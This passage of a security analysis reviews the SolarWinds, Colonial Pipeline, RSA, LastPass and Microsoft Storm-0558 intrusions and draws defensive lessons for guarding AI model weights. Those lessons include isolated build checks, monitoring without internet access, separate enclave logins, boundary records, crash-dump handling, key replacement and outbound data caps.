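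CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware. It had seen victims with such firewalls, where the backdoor tried to connect and failed, and no further intrusion followed. This is unusually good evidence for a preventive measure because it comes from real networks that received the same malware as other victims. SolarWinds independently states that SUNBURST could not affect servers without internet access.

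CISA added that the measure would not work against every type of intrusion and might not be feasible for some agencies, given how they operate. Outside experts similarly objected in SC Magazine that blocking outbound traffic alone would not have protected organisations from infiltration. A firewall in front of Orion would not have stopped the same intruders from using guessed passwords elsewhere. SUNBURST's makers also designed it for servers with internet access and had plenty of those to choose from. If they had been determined to reach a particular customer with a strict firewall, they might have looked for another internal machine to relay their traffic, as the intruders at Target did.

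The objection about feasibility seems weaker for Orion, given what SolarWinds' chief executive had said. CISA also agreed with existing government advice that firewalls should block all traffic in both directions except what an organisation needs. But it thought ordering specific settings for all agencies was impractical, and it had no figures on how many of them had segmented their internal networks. Many organisations probably left their Orion servers free to connect because nobody had asked whether they needed to.

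A few months earlier, Mark Bristow, who led one of CISA's branches, had presented a slide at the same event as Nickels with the line "the firewall is dead", and called identity the new perimeter. His statement and CISA's reply to Wyden apply to different stages of the attack, though they sound contradictory. A firewall could have cut off the backdoor at the start. After the intruders had copied a signing key, they could log in to the cloud from their own computers, and their traffic no longer passed through the victim's firewall.

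### Reproducible builds

SUNSPOT worked because SolarWinds had no independent way to tell whether the finished program matched its source code. Reproducible builds are meant to provide that check by making the same source code always produce a byte-for-byte identical file. Two teams can then compile the code separately and compare hashes. If a clean second server had built Orion from the untouched repository, its file would have differed from the tampered one, and SolarWinds could have found the backdoor before signing the software.

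The comparison is useless if untampered builds also differ, as they usually do. A compiler may write the current time or the name of its working folder into the file, or process source files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove every such difference before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering. The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, keeps a list of the problems it has found across more than 22,000 source packages, according to Reproducible Builds' *Deterministic build systems*. In January 2021 David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation wrote that "almost all software today is not reproducible", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. He expected closed-source software to take longest, because outsiders cannot rebuild a program without its source code.

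SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate user credentials and compares hashes of the results. ITPro's *SolarWinds details 'next generation' software development process* calls this a "parallel build". Caleb Queern of the consulting firm KPMG said in a webcast covered by Cybersecurity Dive that it would double the effort an attacker needs. That is true only if the environments are independent. If one administrator's account works in all three, an intruder who steals it can install the same tampering program in each, and the hashes will still match.

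Reproducible builds also do not show whether the source code is safe. If a dishonest developer puts a backdoor into the repository, or an outside library already contains one, every build will include it. Companies therefore still need people to review changes to the code, because the second build confirms only that the released program contains nothing beyond that code.

### Which software may run inside a weight enclave

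An AI laboratory buys software, as SolarWinds' customers did, but it also writes most of the programs that handle its weights. These include the training and inference programs, which must read the weights unencrypted. An intruder in the laboratory's build system could add a few lines to one of these programs to copy the weights. The laboratory would then sign the altered program and install it in the enclave, so the intruder would not need an account there. The build system for these programs therefore needs the same protection as the enclave, even though it contains no weights.

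A laboratory should not let a program into the enclave just because its maker signed it. It could set up a checking station at the boundary that admits a program only if two separately administered build environments have each built it from reviewed source code and the results have the same hash. The station would then sign the program with its own key, and machines in the enclave would accept only that signature. An attacker could not get code in with only a stolen SolarWinds certificate or a tampered build at a supplier. The station would be an attractive target, so it should do no other work and have its own administrators.

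Some software cannot pass this check. Chip makers may not share the source code for their drivers and built-in software, and without it the laboratory can't rebuild them. The laboratory could require the supplier to build in separate environments, as SolarWinds now does, and to provide evidence of this. It could also pay an outside firm to rebuild the software under a confidentiality agreement. Neither is as good as the laboratory rebuilding the software itself, so it has to rely more on limiting what these programs can read and where they can connect.

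Researchers' own code is also difficult to check, because researchers may change an experiment many times a day and would not tolerate a review and two builds each time. The full check is more realistic for programs with lasting access to the weights, such as the inference server, the storage system and administrators' tools. Experimental code can run without it if it is under the same isolation as interpretability research.

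### Monitoring tools without internet access

The enclave's monitoring system should have no path to the internet, direct or indirect. At SolarWinds' customers, this measure alone stopped a backdoor that had passed every other check. It worked even though nobody knew the backdoor existed, because a firewall rule does not depend on recognising the attacker. CISA told Wyden that it knew of no technology in use, inside or outside government, that would have detected the intrusion as unusual network behaviour.

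The laboratory has to include name lookups in the rule. A server that cannot open connections to the internet may still be allowed to send lookups to the company's DNS server, which may forward them outside. SUNBURST put information about the victim in the names it looked up. Lookups carry far too little data to steal a large model quickly, but an intruder could use them to report that he has got in. Machines in the enclave should look up names only from a fixed internal list.

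This will exclude some products. Many companies now buy monitoring as a cloud service, which cannot work without an outside connection, and other products check their licences or download updates over the internet. The laboratory would have to choose software that runs entirely on its own machines, bring in updates through the checking station, and send alerts to its security staff over a one-way link. The feasibility problem that CISA raised for government agencies is smaller here, because the laboratory can choose tools to suit a new network with one purpose, which an agency with twenty years of accumulated systems cannot do.

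Blocking the monitoring server leaves open the connections that the enclave needs for its work. A tampered monitoring program with broad privileges could pass stolen data to a machine that is allowed to send data out, such as one that answers customers' questions. Monitoring accounts should therefore be able to read performance data and nothing more, and the laboratory also needs numerical caps on outbound data.

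### Logins that the enclave checks itself

The enclave must not accept logins authenticated by the office identity system, even for separate accounts protected by physical security keys. The enclave's own servers have to check those security keys. If the office system checks them and sends the enclave a signed token, an intruder with the office's signing key can forge a token and get in. RAND's proposal to repeat the check every 60 seconds would fail in the same way, because the intruder could forge a new token each time.

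The enclave will probably use login tokens internally so that users can move between services without constantly logging in. The key that signs these tokens then becomes as sensitive as the weights. The laboratory can keep it in a hardware module that signs tokens but does not release the key. An intruder who takes over the identity server could still have the module sign tokens, but only while he has that access. He could not steal the key and forge logins for years. The module should also count its signatures, so that staff can compare the count with the number of recorded logins.

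The list of trusted signers needs equal care, because the intruders in 2020 could add themselves to it. Changes to this list should be very rare in an enclave. The laboratory can require two people to approve each change, and can send an alert about it to staff who have no power to change the list.

A laboratory can test the whole arrangement by attacking itself. It owns the office's signing key, so its testers can forge a token for the most senior researcher, including a claim that she has used her security key. They should present the token to every service in the enclave, including those people tend to forget, such as the backup system and the hypervisor's control page, where an administrator may have turned on single sign-on to save time. Every service should refuse it.

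## Shutdown without a confirmed crossing: Colonial Pipeline, 2021

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its 5,500-mile pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, after criminals encrypted computers on its office network. Nobody has publicly shown that the intruders reached the network that controls the pipeline. The company's own staff stopped the flow of fuel, whereas in Ukraine the intruders entered the control networks through a VPN login and cut the power themselves.

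Most of the evidence comes from Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, and Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, which Colonial had hired to investigate. Both testified to Congress a month after the attack, while the investigation was still going on. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which the US Department of Energy funded, notes that nobody had released a technical report. The laboratory therefore filled some gaps with what was known about the same criminals' other attacks.

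### From an old VPN profile to a ransom note

*Prepared Statement* (Carmakal, 2021) dates the earliest trace of the intruders to 29 April. That day they logged in to a VPN device with an employee's username and password, through an old connection profile that did not require a one-time code. Colonial had believed this login no longer worked, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Colonial Pipeline CEO over ransomware payment* (2021). The password was complex, but the employee had also used it on another website, and Carmakal thought the intruders had probably obtained it there.

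Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that Colonial normally required a code from a security token for remote access (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). He said the company could not see the old VPN and that penetration tests had missed it. Colonial had also postponed a voluntary review by the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security. Blount doubted that the review would have found the VPN, because it worked more like a questionnaire.

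The intruders used DarkSide, a criminal service that supplied ransomware to partners for a share of the profits. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key. DarkSide's partners also copied files before encrypting them and threatened to publish the copies. At Colonial, the intruders took nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours, according to the committee's chairman, and Blount said the files came from a shared drive.

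Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found the ransom note on an office-network computer and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Anyone at Colonial may order work to stop if they think the safety of its systems is at risk. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) says that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that the whole pipeline had stopped. The company had stopped the entire pipeline only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000.

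Colonial paid the ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, the next day. The Justice Department later recovered most of it. Blount told the senators that when he decided to pay, he did not know how much of the network the attack had affected. Staff ran some local lines by hand within hours, but Colonial did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May. By then drivers had been panic buying, and one senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out of fuel.

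### What investigators found about the control network

A senator asked Blount whether the intruders could have changed the pressure or flow in the pipeline. Blount replied that Mandiant had so far "not confirmed any evidence" that they were in the control network, and that DarkSide did not typically attack such networks. Federal agencies had also reported no evidence that the intrusion had affected control systems, according to Nextgov's *Federal Agencies Say 'No Evidence' Hackers Affected Colonial's Operational Technology* (2021). Carmakal's written statement to the House, dated a day after Blount's answer, contains no finding about Colonial's control network.

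The lack of evidence for a crossing is reassuring if Colonial had complete records of connections into its control network, but much less so if the records were patchy. Blount did not say how complete they were. It is still plausible that the intruders never reached the control network, because they wanted money and could get it by encrypting office computers.

Idaho National Laboratory writes that the control network stayed intact and operational, but also that the ransomware encrypted servers that held critical data about the pipeline's operation and were connected to the control systems. The laboratory took the claim about the servers from another publication, and Blount's testimony does not mention it. If it is true, the intruders damaged machines that exchanged data with the control network, even if they never entered it. Whether the boundary held would then depend partly on which side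 of it those servers belonged on.

Colonial claimed "stringent segmentation" in a statement to Vasquez and Behr (2021), in *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked*, and said it had for years blocked direct connections between its control network and the internet. Such a block is useful, but it does not rule out an indirect route through the office network, which was the route of concern on 7 May.

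### Why the pipeline stopped and why it stayed stopped

Colonial said it shut down the pipeline because it feared the malware would spread. Blount wrote that the supervisor wanted to keep it out of the control network, "if it had not already" got there. S&P Global reported that a White House official also gave this as part of the reason, but it called the exact reason unclear at the time. The timing is consistent with Colonial's explanation, since little more than an hour passed between the discovery of the ransom note and the full shutdown. The order came from a control-room supervisor, using an authority that every employee had.

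However, a spokeswoman told Vasquez and Behr that the company had not seen a "high risk" of direct harm to the control network. This is consistent with Blount's statement to the senators that even a one percent chance would have justified the shutdown. Sources in Zetter's *Ransomware Infection on Colonial Pipeline Shows Potential for Worse Gas Disruption* thought that an intruder in the control network, acting alone, probably could not change the flow of fuel, but could trick an operator into changing it by showing false data.

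Poor visibility would explain why a small risk was enough for Colonial to shut down the pipeline. Blount wrote that the company did not know where the attack had started or how far it extended. He told the senators that it probably did not know for days whether the intruders were in the control network. Colonial was also not sure that the attack was purely digital, so employees drove more than 29,000 miles along the pipeline looking for physical damage. eSecurity Planet's *Colonial Pipeline*, a 2026 retrospective, also attributes the shutdown to limited visibility.

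Blount wrote that employees collected readings by hand while the control network "was not visible". This is weaker support for this explanation than it seems, because Colonial had taken control systems offline itself, and the loss of visibility may have been a result of the shutdown rather than a cause. Better records might not have changed the supervisor's decision at dawn, since stopping was the cautious choice, but they could have let Colonial restart sooner.

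The third explanation is that Colonial could not bill its customers. ABC 17 News' *Colonial Pipeline attack* reports that people briefed on the matter told CNN the company shut down the pipeline because its billing system was compromised and it feared it could not work out what to charge. Mediaite's *Colonial Pipeline Shut Down Distribution Because It Couldn’t Bill Customers* (2021) adds that Colonial seemed to avoid the question when CNN asked. According to Argus Media's *Ransomware halts Colonial Pipeline operations*, the shutdown of systems also affected the system that handles nominations, which are shippers' requests to move fuel. Colonial does not own the fuel it carries, so it needs records of what each shipper put in and took out.

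Jonathon Monken, a consultant who had worked on the security of gas supplies, told Vasquez and Behr that a gas pipeline without such records could not be certain of being paid. Colonial denied that financial risk played any part in its decision. Its invoicing system was apparently not fully restored when it restarted the pipeline. Seven of its finance systems came back only in the week of 7 June, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021). On 18 May, another computer failure briefly cut some communications with shippers, but Colonial said deliveries continued. The company could evidently move fuel for a while without all its commercial systems, though it may have restored the most important ones first.

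Colonial probably depended on its office systems for more than billing. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that Colonial had spent the first week restoring the critical office systems it needed to restart safely, but he did not name them. Staff had considered running the whole pipeline by hand but judged that repairing those systems would be quicker. Colonial said in written answers to Congress that its backups let it start restoring critical systems within hours of containing the attack, but that containment and restoration together took several days.

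Fear that the ransomware would spread, made worse by poor visibility, best explains why Colonial stopped the pipeline that morning. Dependence on office systems better explains why most of it stayed stopped for five days. Concerns about billing, reported by unnamed sources, may have contributed, but the supervisor's quick decision and the restart without full invoicing both suggest that they were not the main cause.

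Pipeline companies had long claimed they could run their lines by hand if ransomware locked their office computers. Monken said in Canary Media's *The Colonial pipeline ransomware shutdown* that the attack contradicted this claim. Colonial also lacked the Ukrainian grid companies' experience with manual operation, because many of the people who had once run its pipeline by hand had retired or were about to.

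### US pipeline rules since the attack

Before the attack, TSA mostly relied on voluntary measures. Its first directive, in late May 2021, required pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to CISA and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. They also had to compare their practices with TSA's recommendations and plan how to fix any gaps. Senator Rob Portman pointed out at the June hearing that companies were still not required to adopt specific protections.

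TSA then issued a second directive and rewrote it in July 2022. The revised version required companies to segment their networks so that the control network could keep operating safely if the office network was compromised, and vice versa. TSA's directives expire unless renewed, so in November 2024 the agency proposed permanent regulations. In 2026, eSecurity Planet still described segmentation, monitoring and incident reporting as requirements of the directives.

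The 2022 wording requires more than separating two networks. Colonial may well have had the stringent segmentation it claimed, but its pipeline was still shut down for most of a week. An inspector who checked only the firewall rules could have approved them without discovering that the company could not restart the pipeline without its office systems.

### Finding out quickly whether an enclave's boundary held

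If a laboratory finds ransomware on its office network, it will have to decide whether to stop work in the weight enclave. To decide well, it must be able to find out quickly whether anyone has crossed into the enclave, and one hour would be a reasonable target for a first answer.

The laboratory can start with a device at the boundary that records every connection, including the account, the two machines and the amount of data transferred. The device should send its records over a one-way link to storage that neither office nor enclave administrators can alter. Otherwise, an intruder with an administrator's account could erase the record of his crossing. Staff also need login and command records from machines inside the enclave, in case an intruder has used a valid session.

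The number of permitted connections largely determines whether staff can rule out a crossing within an hour. They can check 40 sessions from the past week by phoning the people who are recorded as opening them, but if office servers make thousands of automatic connections into the enclave every day, nobody can check them all before a manager has to decide. Removing connections therefore helps staff rule out a crossing, in addition to making one harder to carry out.

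The first check should cover at least the previous few weeks, since Colonial's intruders were inside for eight days before they left their note. A spy may have been in the laboratory's network for much longer, so the laboratory should keep at least a year of records for a slower investigation. If the records are incomplete or the two sets disagree, staff should assume that someone has crossed.

Someone who steals weights would leave no ransom note, so a laboratory should run the same check every week and immediately after any serious intrusion on the office network. The weekly checks would also keep staff in practice.

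### A training run without the office network

The enclave must also be able to keep working, or stop safely, while the office network is down. Suppose a laboratory is three weeks into a training run on 10,000 processors, each costing $2 an hour. The weights are in an enclave behind a good firewall, but three supporting services run on the office network: an identity system that checks logins, a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and a server that collects the logs. At 5 a.m. on a Saturday, a security engineer finds ransomware on office computers and disconnects the office from the enclave.

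The training run continues at first, because the processors already have the weights and enough data to keep going. But the engineers can no longer log in or see whether the model is still improving, and unsent logs start filling the local disks. At 9 a.m. a processor fails. The scheduler would normally bring in a spare machine and restart the run from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained weights, but now nothing can restart the run. The idle processors cost $20,000 an hour, which would come to $2.4 million over five days, about as long as Colonial's outage.

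By midday, someone will probably suggest reconnecting the scheduler for ten minutes. Even a brief reconnection would be dangerous, because the scheduler can start programs on every machine in the enclave, and an intruder who controls it may need less than ten minutes. NotPetya did most of its damage at Maersk in seven minutes. Reconnecting the identity system would be at least as dangerous.

Other suggestions may seem safer but also carry risks. An engineer may propose opening a connection only for the logs, but an ordinary network connection also carries replies, and the log server may be infected. Another may plug a mobile phone into an enclave machine to get help from a supplier. Worst of all, a team with a deadline may want to copy the latest checkpoint to a rented cloud account and continue training there, which would mean staff taking the weights out of the enclave themselves. The firewall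 offers little protection against any of this if the people under pressure can change its rules.

The laboratory can avoid most of these temptations by putting the scheduler and log storage inside the enclave, alongside the separate identity system that the Maersk case shows it needs. It also needs internal copies of less obvious services, such as the clock that synchronizes the machines, the store of approved software and the system that holds the keys to encrypted checkpoints. The log storage could hold 30 days of logs. Managers can go without their progress charts until the office network is back.

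If staff cannot establish that the boundary held, the run should stop safely. It should save an encrypted checkpoint and its key inside the enclave, then close all remote sessions. With hourly checkpoints, even an abrupt stop would lose at most an hour of training, worth $20,000 in this example. The idle time afterwards costs far more, but pausing a training run does not disrupt the public as a fuel shortage does. A laboratory can therefore let any engineer on duty stop a run without asking a manager, as Colonial's supervisor could stop the pipeline. It will be more reluctant to stop a public chat service that customers depend on, so that service also needs its own logins, logs and scheduler.

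The laboratory should decide before an emergency who may reconnect the office. Two people should have to agree, and at least one should have no responsibility for the training deadline. They should reconnect one service at a time, only after staff have rebuilt it from a clean copy and checked the boundary records.

The laboratory should also rehearse by disconnecting the whole office network for a weekend while a real training run continues. The one-hour test suggested for the identity system is too short for this, because some dependencies show up only when a disk fills, a software licence is due for automatic renewal or the first processor fails.

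## Secrets copied out of restricted systems: RSA, LastPass and Microsoft

Intruders have copied closely guarded secrets from three companies whose products protect other people's logins: the security company RSA in 2011, the password manager LastPass in 2022, and Microsoft, which discovered its loss in 2023. None of these intrusions stopped anything from working, and the owners kept the originals because the thieves needed only a copy. Someone stealing model weights would also need only a copy, so these cases are closer precedents than the blackouts in Ukraine or the destruction at Maersk.

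### How theft differs from disruption

Victims usually notice disruption quickly, as Maersk and Colonial did, but a theft can stay hidden for much longer. Microsoft began investigating only because a customer, the US State Department, had noticed strange access to its mailboxes. LastPass confirmed the theft of its customers' data almost four months after the first illicit download.

Spare copies help an organisation recover from disruption, but they also make theft easier. Maersk could rebuild its login system because one copy of its directory had survived in West Africa. The LastPass thieves stole a backup, so they never had to enter the data centres that held the live data.

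The intruders in Ukraine needed live control of many breakers at a time they chose. A thief only needs to read one copy of a secret once, and can pick the least protected copy. A company can rebuild wrecked computers, but it can't take back a stolen copy. It can only try to make the copy less useful, which RSA, LastPass and Microsoft could all do to some extent by changing keys.

### RSA's token seeds, 2011

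RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing code as a second proof of identity. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can calculate the same codes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major incidents, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that tens of millions of people used the tokens.

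Two former RSA executives, Sam Curry and Dave Castignola, described the theft in a podcast after a ten-year non-disclosure agreement expired (Cybereason, *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 1*). In the second part, Cybereason's *RSA Breach*, they say the stolen SecurID data was encrypted and the thieves needed a separate key to read it. The intruders corrupted an RSA tool that was supposed to stop encrypted data from leaving the network, and they got the data out.

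The intruders got into RSA through an emailed spreadsheet. Schneier's *Details of the RSA Hack* relays findings by the security company F-Secure that the message claimed to come from a recruiting website and contained one line asking the recipient to open the file. The spreadsheet looked blank except for an X in the first box. ITPro's *The file that helped hack RSA found* reports that it installed Poison Ivy, a remote-access program that gave the intruders control of the computer and of every network drive its user could open. Curry adds that the intruders had first hacked a human resources partner with weaker security, which fits poorly with F-Secure's finding that they forged the sender. He says only that they then gained higher privileges and moved through the organisation, so it is unclear how they reached the SecurID data.

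It is also disputed whether the thieves could ever use what they took. Curry says that they got only about half of the SecurID data, and that someone attacked RSA again five weeks later. In October 2011 RSA found evidence that these later intruders were looking for the encryption key. Curry concluded that they had never had it and that the breach was "probably a non-event".

Curry's conclusion is weaker than he makes it sound. By his own account, two separate groups were inside RSA in March, and one had hacked the other, so one group could have had the key while the other was still looking for it. Curry had been RSA's chief technology officer and has an obvious interest in showing that the breach did no harm. The Cyber Safety Review Board writes simply that the intruders stole the secret keys behind the tokens' codes, although RSA was not the subject of its review. In any case, RSA had to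 treat the seeds as compromised. Within a week, about 1,200 of its 2,400 employees had left their normal work to deal with customers and rebuild its systems.

### LastPass's customer backups, 2022

LastPass stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault that only the customer's master password can open. It kept backups of its customer database, including the vaults, in Amazon's cloud. The most detailed account of the theft of these backups is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), a decision by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

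Nobody could download and read the backup without three secrets:

- An access key for Amazon's storage service.
- A storage key that decrypted the backup, which LastPass kept in encrypted form among its source code.
- A decryption key that unlocked the storage key, which only four senior employees had, in their LastPass business vaults.

This design was sensible because no single theft would have been enough. In August 2022, intruders took over a software developer's company laptop. After the developer had logged in with two-factor authentication, they used his access to enter the development environment. They copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which included the encrypted storage key. An Amazon alert exposed them on 11 August, when they tried to run commands that the developer's account was not allowed to use. Nobody found out how they had got onto the laptop, partly because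 they had hidden their activity and partly because a scheduled system upgrade had coincided with the intrusion.

On 12 August, the day LastPass opened a formal investigation, an intruder broke into the home computer of one of the four senior employees, an engineer in the United States. The intruder used a known flaw in an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films, to install software that recorded the engineer's keystrokes, including his master password. The intruder then got past the second proof of identity with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as trusted. The master password opened both the engineer's personal and business accounts because he had linked them, as LastPass encouraged staff to do.

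LastPass thought the storage key was still safe because the decryption key was stored elsewhere. It spent six weeks rebuilding the development environment, and it replaced the Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. Amazon's logs show downloads from the backup between 19 August and 22 September, and on 20 August the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's business vault. Replacing the access keys evidently achieved little, presumably because the new ones went into a vault the intruder could already open.

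Amazon sent another alert on 15 October to a mailing list with only one LastPass employee. The others on the list worked for GoTo, the business LastPass was separating from, and the two sides were confused about who should respond. LastPass's security team heard about the alert 18 days later.

### What the regulator decided about LastPass

The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 in November 2025, less than half of what it had first proposed. It objected to LastPass letting senior staff open their business vaults on personal devices and letting staff link those vaults to personal accounts. Reaching LastPass's internal network from outside required a company laptop, a VPN and a second proof of identity. But the engineer could open his vault, which held the keys to customers' data, in a web browser on any computer.

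The thieves obtained readable email addresses of about 1.6 million British customers. They also copied the vaults of 1.2 million. The ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), a summary of the decision, notes that the passwords inside stayed encrypted. The regulator saw no evidence that anyone had opened a vault and rated the infringements as low in seriousness.

ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports a claim by an investigator known as ZachXBT that hackers stole $12.38 million in cryptocurrency from LastPass users on two days in December 2024. This doesn't prove that the hackers used the stolen vaults, since they could have taken the money in other ways. But it is plausible, because someone with a copy of a vault can keep guessing its master password for years and LastPass cannot lock them out. The company said that guessing would take millions of years if customers had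 used its default settings, but some had not.

It also remains uncertain whether one group carried out both intrusions, and how the second intruder chose the engineer.

### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

Storm-0558, a group that the Cyber Safety Review Board links to the Chinese state, obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for its consumer services. The group used the key to forge tokens, as the SolarWinds intruders had done with their victims' keys. A separate flaw made Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted business email service, accept tokens signed with the consumer key, so the group could open almost any mailbox there. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

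Microsoft restricted access to the key much more strictly than LastPass did with its secrets. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes an isolated production network whose staff passed background checks and used dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware tokens. They could not read email or browse the web there, and their access was limited in time and scope. Intruders still obtained the key, although these controls resemble those that security experts recommend for an enclave holding model weights.

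Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys infrequently and by hand. After one replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them. It had no alert for keys that were too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up the manual replacements, finished automating them or set up such an alert.

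### The crash dump that nobody found

In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the key had leaked. It centred on a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails so that engineers can find the fault. Microsoft corrected the explanation on the same page in March 2024.

| Point | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a crash dump | A dump from April 2021 contained it | Microsoft has not found such a dump |
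| Effect of a timing fault in the software | It let the key into the dump | It affected whether the dump could leave the isolated network |
| Moving dumps to the internet-connected office network | Consistent with the standard process | Not prohibited at the time; prohibited now |
| How the thieves got the key | Most probably from the dump, through an engineer's hacked account | Leading hypothesis: mistakes let the key out, and the thieves reached it through that account |

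After the correction, the general idea is still possible but no longer has evidence behind it. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough. It considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft came to regard the crash dump as no more likely than the other theories. The Board also criticised Microsoft for taking six months to correct the error, during which customers could believe that the company had found and closed the gap.

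The compromise of the engineer's account is better established. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the laptop of an Affirmed engineer. Microsoft gave him a login and let the laptop onto its office network. Between April and August 2021, the group used a captured token to pose as him and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks this intrusion is probably connected to the theft of the key because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence of a connection.

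The crash dump is therefore not the proven cause, but it is still a useful warning for laboratories. Microsoft found that its rules had allowed memory contents from its most restricted machines to move to an office network.

### Counting every copy of the weights

Every copy of the weights needs the same protection as the main one, including accidental copies. Training saves checkpoints, engineers convert a finished model into smaller formats, and each data centre that serves customers has its own copy. Backups, snapshots of virtual machines and disks sent away for repair may contain more copies.

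Crash dumps are easy to overlook because they look like technical waste. An ordinary dump saves a machine's main memory, which the weights may pass through on their way to the AI chips. Some debugging tools can also save the chips' own memory. If a laboratory spreads a model over 16 machines, a dump from one machine might contain a sixteenth of the weights. That part is of little use alone, but a cluster that crashes often could leave the other fifteen parts in the same debugging folder.

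The laboratory should debug such crashes inside the enclave and delete the dumps there. Scanning outgoing dumps for secrets is a weak alternative. Microsoft's scanners missed a key, and the company acknowledged in a 2024 update that its investigations had found limitations in the technology. Weights may be even harder to recognise if they are incomplete, compressed or in an unfamiliar format.

A register would help, listing each copy's location, responsible person, encryption key and deletion date. Staff can check it against the storage in use. If the enclave's disks hold 500 terabytes and the register and other known data account for 460, someone has to explain the remaining 40. This check would not reveal copies outside the enclave, so the laboratory also has to search office storage and cloud accounts. Microsoft (2023) reported that an employee published a link that gave far too much access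 to an internal storage account while contributing to open-source AI models. Nothing suggests the employee meant harm, and a researcher sharing a model with colleagues could make the same mistake.

### The devices of people with access

When it announced the fine, the ICO (2025) advised organisations to restrict access to specific groups of users where they find a risk. LastPass had already restricted its decryption key to four people, and an intruder still obtained it from one of them. Giving fewer people access to weights, as some of RAND's experts wanted, would help, but the LastPass case suggests that what each person can do, and from which computer, matters more.

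The enclave's boundary therefore includes every device from which someone can reach the weights or the secrets that give access to them. Staff should be unable to use enclave credentials on a personal computer or phone, and should not store them in an ordinary password manager. A physical security key whose secret never leaves the device is safer than a password, because a keylogger cannot capture that secret. The enclave should not use trusted-device cookies, since they let an intruder skip the second authentication step.

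The laboratory has to limit what is installed on these devices, even if it owns them. The LastPass developer's laptop belonged to the company, and the ICO accepted that banning personal devices would have reduced the risk without removing it. The limits will irritate researchers who like to try new tools. They are easier to apply if staff use separate workstations for the enclave, as the Maersk case also suggests.

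An AI laboratory that buys a start-up may want the start-up's researchers working on its main models within days. It should give them new computers and accounts and keep their old laptops off its network, which costs very little compared with the purchase. The Cyber Safety Review Board warns that intruders may target a small company because a larger one is about to buy it.

### Replacing the keys that protect weights

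Changing a signing key works because a server checks every token. Once Microsoft removed the 2016 key from the list of valid keys, the forged tokens stopped working. Decrypting a file on one's own computer involves no such check, so a thief who has an encrypted copy of the weights and its key can still open that copy after the laboratory changes its own key.

Replacing the key helps if an intruder has only the encrypted backup or only its key. If he steals a backup without its key, staff can encrypt their remaining copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. The stolen backup is then useless unless he copied the old key before it was destroyed or can break the encryption. This works best if each backup has its own key, because staff can then destroy one key without re-encrypting everything.

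After a theft, the laboratory has to change the key that encrypts the data itself. Storage systems often encrypt this inner key with an outer one, as LastPass did. Changing only the outer key takes seconds and avoids re-encrypting all the data, but a thief who has copied the encrypted inner key can still decrypt it with the old outer key. After the first intrusion, LastPass should have changed the inner key, re-encrypted the backup and stored the new outer key where no personal computer could reach it.

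The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies replace keys automatically and often, for example every month, and keep them in isolated hardware. It also recommends keeping logs of all access to these keys while they are in use and for at least two years afterwards. For weights, a similar rule would mean keeping access logs for as long as the model is worth stealing. A laboratory should rehearse key replacement on a test system, because an outage during a real replacement may tempt managers to stop replacing keys, as happened at Microsoft.

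### Where a key differs from a set of weights

A signing key is small enough to send in a single message, photograph or write down, so no practical limit on outbound data would have stopped one from leaving Microsoft. Model weights are so large that moving them takes time and may be noticed.

The owner of a stolen key can make it useless by revoking it. Microsoft (2023) could tell its customers that there was no immediate risk because it had already invalidated the stolen key. The thieves then exposed themselves by continuing to use the key, because nobody else had a reason to use it. A laboratory cannot revoke stolen weights, and it cannot detect their use if the thief runs them on his own computers. A newer model may make the stolen one less valuable, but that could take a year or more.

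RSA's analysts let the intruders stay for a while to study them, and planned to remove them all at once on a chosen day. That can be reasonable if the company can replace what it might lose. A laboratory can't undo the theft of its weights, so if it finds intruders near them, it should cut the connection first, even though it may learn less about the intruders.

The size of the weights protects them only if every copy is behind a limit on outbound data. The LastPass thieves took a few short keys and then downloaded the backup directly from Amazon's storage, so they did not have to move it through the engineer's home computer or the company's offices. A laboratory that keeps an encrypted copy of its weights in ordinary cloud storage could lose them the same way, however tightly it restricts connections out of its enclave.

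## Limits on outbound data and the size of model weights

A laboratory can cap how much data leaves the weight enclave in a given time. Because the weights of a leading model are so large, this outbound limit can be low enough that a complete copy would take months or years to get out. The defence depends on the size of the weights, so it would have been of little use to Target. Unlike the alerts that Target's staff did not act on, a cap slows a thief even if nobody has noticed him.

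### How long a copy takes to leave

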